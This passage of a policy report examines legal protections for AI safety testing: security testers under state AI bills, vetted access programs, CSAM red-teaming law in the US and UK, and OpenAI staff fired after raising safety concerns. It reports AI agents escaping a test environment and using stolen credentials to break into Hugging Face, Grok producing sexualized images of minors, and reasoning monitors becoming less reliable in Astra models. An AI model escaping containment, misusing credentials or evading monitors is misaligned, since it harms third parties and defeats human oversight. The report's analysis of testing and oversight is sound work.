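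Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may refuse to help legitimate security testers. Suppose a hospital hires a tester, who asks a model to pick out the weakest points from a scan of the hospital's network. A criminal might make the same request. The duty gives the developer one more reason to refuse both, and most of the bills give the developer no reason to ask whether the tester has permission.

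Disclose.io calls this argument an inference, since no bill tells developers to refuse such requests. The bills also apply only to disasters. A cyberattack would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the state, or cause over $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary security test would approach. Disclose.io replies that developers restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to a disaster, before knowing how much damage a request will cause, and that routine security work may depend on the same capability.

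That is plausible, but developers were already refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted these bills, so the laws may only give them another justification for what they would do anyway. A better test would be to send models the same legitimate security requests before and after a law takes effect and count the refusals. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so there is still time to run the first round.

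The bills also define the danger differently. Those still pending in Michigan and Illinois refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which could describe any attack in which someone used AI. California's law and several others concern a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. That excludes cases where a person directs each step, but it might include an automated scanner that a company has hired someone to run. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond what the owner has authorized, that damages data or a system, so an authorized test falls outside the definition.

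Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording to other states. It also wants each law to state that developers need not refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. It concedes that the laws do not require refusal or monitoring now, but the statement would give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers questions about hacking.

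### Verified access for security researchers

A developer can also ask security researchers to prove who they are and then give them a more permissive model, as OpenAI does through *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated monitors for suspicious activity may interfere with legitimate security work. Researchers and teams who need more capable or permissive models for defensive work can ask to join an invitation-only tier.

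In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests from vetted users. OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company was moving from limiting what its models can do to controlling who may use the most sensitive capabilities.

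The hospital's tester would benefit, because a verified user should get fewer refusals. Verification does much less for someone who wants to test the model itself, because users with trusted access still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use. A verified researcher who looks for jailbreaks can still lose the account. The program permits people to use the model for defense, but it doesn't protect those who look for faults in the model, as a technical safe harbor would.

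People without an employer may also find it harder to qualify. Disclose.io wants developers to publish what they mean by "vetted", so that independent researchers know what they have to prove. A published standard would help rejected applicants show that the developer had treated them unfairly.

### Misuse, vetting and harm to others

Developers can reasonably object to the technical safe harbor because criminals can claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, and that a developer can still act against everyone else. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the promise does not cover criminals and the developer can sue them later.

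The argument is less convincing for account suspensions, because a developer suspends an account to stop harm that may still be going on. If someone is extracting instructions for a biological weapon, a finding of bad faith afterwards comes too late to stop them. Longpre and colleagues' registration scheme reduces this danger by giving the developer a name, an institution and a list of topics to check. They acknowledged that the trade-off needed more empirical study and that others might weigh it differently.

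The harm someone can do by posing as a researcher depends heavily on the subject. Making a chatbot produce insults does little damage before the developer notices, but getting it to answer a weapons question could be disastrous. A developer could protect accounts broadly for research on bias, privacy or bad advice, and require advance approval for the few subjects where a single answer is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat biological risks separately in their private programs, so they would mainly need to add the broad protection for everything else.

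Checking researchers also costs money. In 2024 some applicants to research programs never heard back, which Longpre and colleagues thought was partly due to a backlog at companies that had assigned few staff to the task. Leaving the decision to universities would spare developers that work but give it to institutions that earn nothing from the models. OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of security users suggests that a large developer can check many people when it wants to. But judging a research plan is much harder than checking an identity, and the appeal process would need people who can judge research plans.

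Harm to third parties is a more fundamental limit, because a developer can give up only its own legal claims. GitHub states in its safe harbor that it "cannot bind any third party", and HackerOne's AI version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This limit mattered little when researchers typed questions into a chatbot, but it has become much more important now that they test agents that can act on other people's websites.

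Disclose.io mentions a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Something similar could happen to an outside researcher whose agent leaves the site it was supposed to test. Even if OpenAI had promised not to sue that researcher, the company whose systems the agent reached could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

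GitHub's practice of getting a third party's promise before sharing a report would not help either, because nobody knows in advance which system an agent will reach. OpenAI's safety bounty leaves this risk with the researcher. It requires anyone who tests how OpenAI's agents use certain outside tools to follow those tools' terms of service.

Researchers can reduce the danger by testing agents offline on copies of websites. They would then miss some of the failures that appear only on real sites, and a capable agent might still find a way onto the internet. For tests on the open internet, a researcher needs an employer, an insurer or someone else who will pay if the agent damages a stranger's system, and no developer's safe harbor provides that cover.

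## Testing image models for illegal abuse imagery

A developer cannot waive criminal law, which matters most when testing whether image models will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Making or possessing such material is generally a crime in the United States and Britain, and AI-made images usually count. A tester may therefore commit an offense as soon as a model's safeguards fail, even if the developer invited the test.

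The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds illegal abuse imagery and gets it taken down, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. That was more than 260 times the previous year's number, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The IWF found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But many offenders run open models themselves, so better testing by large companies would address only part of the problem.

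### What US law forbids

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has done much of the legal work on this subject. Writing for Stanford CIS (2025), the university's center for internet law, she noted that using a computer to create CSAM of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades. The federal offenses require a person to act knowingly but have no general exception for good motives. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), an appeals court rejected a radio journalist's argument that the First Amendment protected him because he had sent and received CSAM to research a story.

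The Constitution protects some computer-made images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images that involve no real child and are not legally obscene. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines how such constitutional limits affect prosecutions over AI-made images. Sexual images that use a real child's likeness are not protected speech.

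A tester can hardly rely on this distinction, because it depends on an image that does not exist until after the test. The model may have learned from photographs of real children and may produce a recognizable face. A jury may also find a wholly invented image obscene.

Federal law offers one narrow defense to people charged with possession if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The defense does not cover creating an image, and a test that finds a serious weakness could easily produce more than two.

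An outside researcher whose test of a commercial model succeeds could face a police investigation as well as a closed account. US online services must report apparent CSAM that they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) expected platforms to report all such AI-made images, including those that the Constitution protects.

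*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that under German law, developers and researchers who provide a model may also be at legal risk because of what users generate, though they can take steps to reduce that risk.

### What developers do instead

Few companies discuss this testing publicly. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) suggests that companies may fear legal consequences. Known alternatives include removing abuse images from training data, drawing conclusions from lawful outputs, and working with an organization that has legal authority to handle the material. The federal government has given that authority only to NCMEC.

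None of these fully replaces a direct test. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results with harmless images. After her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept, the model could still produce images that included it. A developer that has filtered its training data therefore still does not know whether its model can produce what was filtered out.

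Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, depends on authorized partners to store and review CSAM. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, said that waiting for their feedback slows the work. He said Thorn would do more red teaming itself, but "there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than most of the testimony about AI research, because a named organization said what work it is not doing and why. Mithani's article mentions no prosecution of a good-faith tester, so the uncertainty alone may have deterred Thorn.

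Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles, which include such testing. The Tech Coalition, a child-safety industry group, recommends red teaming before release and sometimes again after a model changes. It also warns in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* of legal and ethical limits on what testers may generate directly.

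Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the issue prominent at the start of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reproduces a post from Grok's account acknowledging that it had shared a sexualized image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Pfefferkorn responded in the *New York Times* with *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), arguing that current law does not properly separate well-meaning testers from malicious users and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing.

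Legal fear only partly explains what happened at xAI. Grok also produced sexualized images of adults without their consent. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images, so xAI could probably have tested for them privately without breaking that law.

### Bills in the United States

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that test their models for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some states have already acted. Arkansas, for example, exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. A federal safe harbor would still leave companies open to state prosecution unless Congress also overrode state law.

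Three federal bills come close to the subject, but none would protect a person who tests a model's outputs.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senator Cornyn introduced with Senator Andy Kim in July 2025, would limit the liability of developers who screen their training data for CSAM. It was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*.

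In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar federal agencies from using image and video models that do not meet standards on abuse imagery, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary test program for vendors. No clause protects a vendor that generates an illegal image while testing. The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee on July 21, and FastDemocracy's page for it showed no further action in August.

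Warner's bill could make some testing riskier. It would prohibit making or selling tools that are mainly designed and promoted to get around a model's protections against CSAM. Developers could sue violators for either their actual losses or a fixed $50,000. The bill has no exception for safety testing, so a company that sells red-teaming software to test these protections might be sued by the developer whose model it tests.

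The Safe Cloud Storage Act has gone furthest. It would protect approved cloud companies from criminal charges and civil claims when they store CSAM for the police. To qualify, a company must meet security requirements and have a contract with a law enforcement agency, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, and the House received it the next day but had not voted on it as of the last status in Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The bill does not help model testers, but the Senate's vote shows that senators will accept immunity in this area for organizations vetted in advance.

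### The UK authorization scheme

Britain also chose to vet testers in advance. In November 2025 the government announced that it would let "authorised testers" examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Home Office minister David Hanson (2025) explained the change to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, writing that companies that try to test for illegal imagery are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

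The government's Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, it allowed the Secretary of State, or people specified in regulations, to test image generators for child abuse imagery. The amendments extended the power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and written material such as advice on grooming children.

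The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026. Under section 111, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorized people a defense to a list of offenses. Authorized people may test whether ordinary technology could be used to create prohibited material and investigate whether someone built or adapted a tool for that purpose.

The act leaves most of the details to the regulations, which can:

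- attach conditions to an authorization;
- let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw it;
- create offenses, punishable by a fine, for breaking the conditions;
- charge fees to recover the government's costs.

The act does not restrict authorization to companies or require a university post, but the government has spoken of authorizing AI developers and child protection organizations such as the IWF, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The government also planned a group of experts to advise on keeping data secure, preventing leaks and protecting testers' wellbeing. An independent researcher could apply in principle, but would probably struggle to meet security conditions designed for organizations.

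Section 111 took effect on June 29, 2026, but it only lets the minister create the scheme by regulation. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, as Hanson explained in the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Until it does, nobody can use the defense, and testers in Britain face much the same criminal law as before the announcement.

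Whoever drafts the regulations will have to decide what happens when an authorized tester breaks a minor condition, such as filing a record late. A fine would be manageable, but if the tester also lost the defense, a clerical mistake could expose them to prosecution for making CSAM, and cautious organizations might not apply for authorization.

### Discretion, a defense in court, or prior authorization

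A government can protect these testers in three main ways. Prosecutors can announce that they will not bring charges, legislators can create a defense that testers can raise in court, or an official can authorize particular testers before they start.

| | Certainty before a test | Number of testers | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' discretion | Low to moderate, since a new administration can reverse the policy | Potentially many under a public policy, very few under private agreements | Moderate, since prosecutors can still charge impostors |
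| Statutory defense | Moderate, since the wording is fixed but a court decides whether it applies | Potentially many | Highest, since anyone caught can claim to have been testing |
| Prior authorization | High for people who keep to the conditions | Few | Lowest, since officials check testers first |

The Justice Department could act fastest, by publishing a "comfort letter" similar to its 2022 policy on security research. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but that this would not work for the whole industry. Neither the letter nor the agreements would bind state prosecutors. An executive order could also protect testers, but the next president could revoke it.

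Britain's new offense of making or possessing an image generator for child abuse imagery carries up to five years in prison and had not taken effect by August 2026. Defendants can escape conviction by proving in court that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester might well succeed with that defense, but only after being arrested, losing their computers and perhaps being publicly accused of a child abuse offense. Many people would refuse that risk even if certain of acquittal.

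Certainty matters especially here because the penalty is severe and an employer cannot serve a prison sentence for its staff. In the earlier invented example, a researcher with a safe account and an employer who paid the legal bills faced costs of $4,500 for a study worth $10,000. If that researcher regards a criminal charge as a $5 million loss, a perceived risk of about one in 900 would be enough to stop the study. A vague assurance may not bring the risk below that level, but an authorization might, by giving the researcher the kind of certainty military doctors had that an active-duty patient could not sue.

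Prior authorization is therefore the best of the three approaches for this subject, even though it would suit most AI research poorly. An official choosing who may test a chatbot for political bias would have a reason to exclude critics. For CSAM, the danger of an offender posing as a researcher is much greater, and a few capable teams could test the most widely used models. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would still help keep the minister from quietly favoring the companies' own staff over independent testers.

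Pfefferkorn suggests preventing abuse of legal immunity in the United States by limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but also every outside researcher without a contract. The proposal by Longpre and colleagues aims to protect those researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Under Pfefferkorn's limit, they would need the developer's agreement before testing for CSAM, so the developer would control who can discover its failures.

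Section 111 also does not require a developer to give a charity with British authorization access to its model or to keep the charity's account active, and it provides no defense under foreign law. American law could still apply if a British team tested a model on servers in the United States or sent the resulting images to the developer's engineers there. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how far the two countries' laws on AI-made images differ.

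### Support and objections

Child protection groups welcomed the British plan, and some wanted it to go further. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, said it "could be a vital step" toward making products safe before release. The NSPCC, a children's charity, told the BBC that the government should impose a mandatory duty on developers to use the new testing provision. That concern is sensible, because a careless company could still choose not to test even if it had a legal defense for doing so. The defense would have to come before the duty, or the law would require companies to do something that might be a crime.

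In the United States, Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection that a safe harbor would help large technology companies that ought to be punished. But Congress could protect testing and still hold a company responsible for ignoring the results or releasing an unsafe model.

Civil liberties groups do not seem to have taken a prominent position on testing. Their main concern with laws in this area has been free expression, and the 2002 ruling gives them a reason to watch how any safe harbor describes the images it covers. If Congress protected tests that produce "illegal" AI images without defining the term, prosecutors might argue that Congress considered all such images criminal, including those the Constitution protects. Congress could avoid this by stating that the safe harbor does not change which images are unlawful.

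## Employees of AI companies who raised safety concerns, 2024 to 2026

Employees of an AI company can test its models as part of their job, so they do not need a safe harbor for testing. They get into trouble for telling other people what they know. Most of the well-documented cases since 2024 come from OpenAI, but OpenAI has also had more press coverage than its rivals, so similar disputes elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

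### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, in an agreement that also forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Because OpenAI was private, former employees could usually sell their equity only in sales the company organized, and they also feared being excluded from those.

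Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity. He said it made up most of his family's wealth.

After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity. OpenAI removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

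If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat to take them worked only because people believed it. The secrecy clause helped, because it kept those who had signed from discussing the agreement with those about to leave. One person's refusal to sign, once it became public, led OpenAI to release many others who had already signed.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said OpenAI had required staff to get its permission before giving information to regulators and to waive any whistleblower award, which could break the SEC's rule against impeding tips. OpenAI replied that its policies upheld employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticizing the company.

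### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

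- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
- Staff should be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

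The fourth principle requires the most of a company, because the employee judges whether the other processes have failed. The signers tried to limit this by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

About half of the letter's signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had dropped its written ban on criticism only weeks earlier, but this evidently did not reassure everyone the ban had covered. The three prominent AI researchers who endorsed the letter, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, worked for neither company and had much less to lose.

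That August, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI months before, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at the company on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work). He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

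### Two earlier disputes over dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI more capable than people. He later said he had sent three outside researchers a document of safety ideas for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He had also warned the board that OpenAI's security was poor, but OpenAI denied that this led to his dismissal. The detailed account of the firing is Aschenbrenner's own, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*.

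Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules for using its products. She told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and she raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. TechSpot reports that a male colleague had made the accusation. Beiermeister called it "absolutely false", according to Futurism.

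The timing is suggestive, but managers often disagree about products and sometimes lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. Even if Beiermeister's objection did contribute to her firing, the law may not have protected it. Trevor Murray could sue UBS because he had reported something that Sarbanes-Oxley covers, but a plan to offer legal sexual content to adults is hard to describe as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, say almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers notice this.

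### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. The company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz's summary of the report (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

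Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, and METR released a detailed report in late August. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

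On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines their account in the letter with what each of them posted online.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
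| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; joint work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Co-led the program that builds safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

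OpenAI has given its reasons only in general terms. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). That wording suggests this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

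More details emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

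### Where the accounts conflict

Nobody disputes that the three talked to outside safety organizations, or that OpenAI had asked for an outside investigation. OpenAI and the three disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and how clear the rules were. OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on.

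Both claims about the rules could be accurate, because a company may have a clear general rule against sharing designs and still have no settled practice for what a technical contact can tell an evaluator who is already reading its internal records.

The disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence, because a security-conscious person with nothing to hide would have as good a reason to use them as someone leaking secrets. Their deletion also removed the record that might have settled the question. Korbak and colleagues did not mention the Signal chats in their letter, though they answered several other accusations in detail, including one about a memo to the board that they had heard only as a rumor.

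The three also denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about a design that made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the site's September 1 article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason not to leak, but it isn't evidence of what they told Greenblatt in private.

OpenAI has not given specifics, so outsiders are left comparing three detailed denials with a general accusation. The company may have innocent reasons for this, since employers often keep personnel matters private and describing a leak can spread it further. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put its concerns to the three in writing, and called the firing "pretextual".

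Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on October 29. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups.

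### Why the firings could silence other staff

Korbak and colleagues argue that people cannot stay within rules they do not know. If conduct that was normal one month gets someone fired the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang added that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why."

Under the decision model from the start of this report, this fear can do a lot of damage even when dismissal is unlikely. Suppose an OpenAI engineer is deciding whether to answer a technical question from METR. A good answer may be valuable to the public, but it is worth perhaps $1,000 to the engineer in professional satisfaction. Losing the job would cost $500,000 in pay and unvested shares. With these invented figures, silence is the sensible choice if the chance of dismissal is above one in 500. Even an engineer who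 doesn't believe that OpenAI punishes honesty could reasonably stay silent, because a manager might misjudge the message.

OpenAI could lower that estimate by explaining what the three did wrong, if it can do so safely. An engineer who learned that they had sent out model designs, for example, might feel safe answering an ordinary question about test results. Korbak and colleagues similarly asked for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

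Most of the evidence that the firings have silenced anyone comes from the three people who were fired, and they have an obvious interest in the claim. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate about safety. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

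Staff had spoken collectively before. In July, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. A company can fire one critic more easily than 394. If fewer OpenAI employees signed a later petition with similar demands, or more of them asked for anonymity, that could be rough evidence of the chilling effect.

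### Reporting concerns inside the company

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives internally that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, the executives answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

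Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished these two employees. The warning reached people with the power to act, who prioritized the schedule, so a ban on retaliation would have made no difference. On October 29, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have caught the problem, but a replay is easier than a live test because the company already knows what to look for.

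The Right to Warn signers wanted an anonymous route past management for such cases. By the end of 2024, companies had begun to offer parts of one. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which forbids retaliation, gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognizes their right to go to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic promised that staff could report suspected breaches anonymously. The reports go to the officer responsible for the policy, or to the board if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

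These routes differ in scope. Employees can use Anthropic's to report that the company has broken its own policy, but it is unclear whether they can use it to report that the policy is too weak. At both companies, company staff assess reports first. The independent organization the signers proposed would be closer to NASA, which pilots trusted more than the FAA with safety reports.

An outside evaluator such as METR looks like a natural candidate for that role. OpenAI says it is finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Those arrangements settle what evaluators can see, but the October firings show that employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator without being asked, because the person who built a test often knows about weaknesses that its results do not reveal.

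### Resigning in public

Some employees resign instead. They no longer have to fear dismissal, but they suffer many of the same losses. They give up their salary and unvested shares, can no longer see what the company does next, and usually remain bound by confidentiality.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the decision, and the resignation drew the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Within days Altman made his promise about outside evaluators, which NPR describes as a response to the safety concerns. OpenAI was also under pressure from METR's report on the break-in, which had just been published, and from competition with Anthropic, which had already expanded evaluators' access.

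David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, but made no specific commitments.

Kokotajlo's departure led to the most definite change of the three, and he had asked for something a company could grant in a single announcement. A warning about extinction matters more if it is right, but it doesn't include a specific change a company could make, such as deleting a clause. Public attention also depends on novelty. Coxon spoke two months after a dramatic security failure, and the tenth researcher to resign with a similar warning may get less notice than the first.

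### Secrets that are also safety information

OpenAI has secrets that others want. Before the three dismissals became public, the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. A rival that learned how a leading model works could save a great deal of research, and a careless leak could also help people who want to misuse a model. A company that never disciplined anyone for leaking would struggle to keep its secrets.

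Some facts are both trade secrets and warnings. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read that text to catch harmful plans. Korbak had investigated why this monitoring had become less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models. A design change that causes such a drop may be commercially valuable and may also mean that an important safeguard no longer works.

An employee could often tell an evaluator about the drop without describing the design. That would warn the evaluator, but it might not be enough to judge whether the problem can be fixed. Balesni faced a harder version of this conflict because he was trying to get competing companies to agree on limits. Companies can hardly agree not to build something unless their staff can describe roughly what it is. Korbak and colleagues say that this work requires extensive communication with outsiders and that senior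 people at OpenAI knew about and supported it.

Under a general confidentiality rule, each employee must decide alone how to weigh confidentiality against raising a safety concern, and the company judges that decision afterwards. A written list of approved contacts and subjects would remove most of the guesswork. Employees could ask for permission for anything not on the list, and the company would have to answer by a fixed deadline so that it could not block a warning by ignoring the request.

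Korbak and Balesni had nothing to back up their account like the stamped strip that NASA returns to pilots as proof that they filed a safety report. If OpenAI kept the only record of such conversations, staff might hesitate to criticize their managers. An evaluator could also keep a copy, under a duty of confidentiality, and produce it if the company later accused someone of leaking.

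## Whistleblower laws written for AI workers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. An AI company can take serious risks without breaking any law, as the Right to Warn signers complained in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has long protected warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Laws for private-sector workers, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's general whistleblower law covers every industry but protects only reports of lawbreaking, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

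Legislators can close this gap by making more dangerous conduct illegal, so that existing protections apply to people who report it, or by protecting warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Recent state laws do some of both.

### State laws and the EU directive

California was the first state to pass whistleblower protections written for AI workers, in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the transparency act that also requires incident reports. Illinois copied most of that act's whistleblower section in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Connecticut included a shorter version in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so AI workers there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers all industries. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report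 breaches of the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York section 740 | Illinois AI act | Connecticut AI act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2022 (current version) | January 2027 | October 2026 | August 2026 for the AI Act |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees | Same as California | Same as California | Workers, former workers, volunteers |
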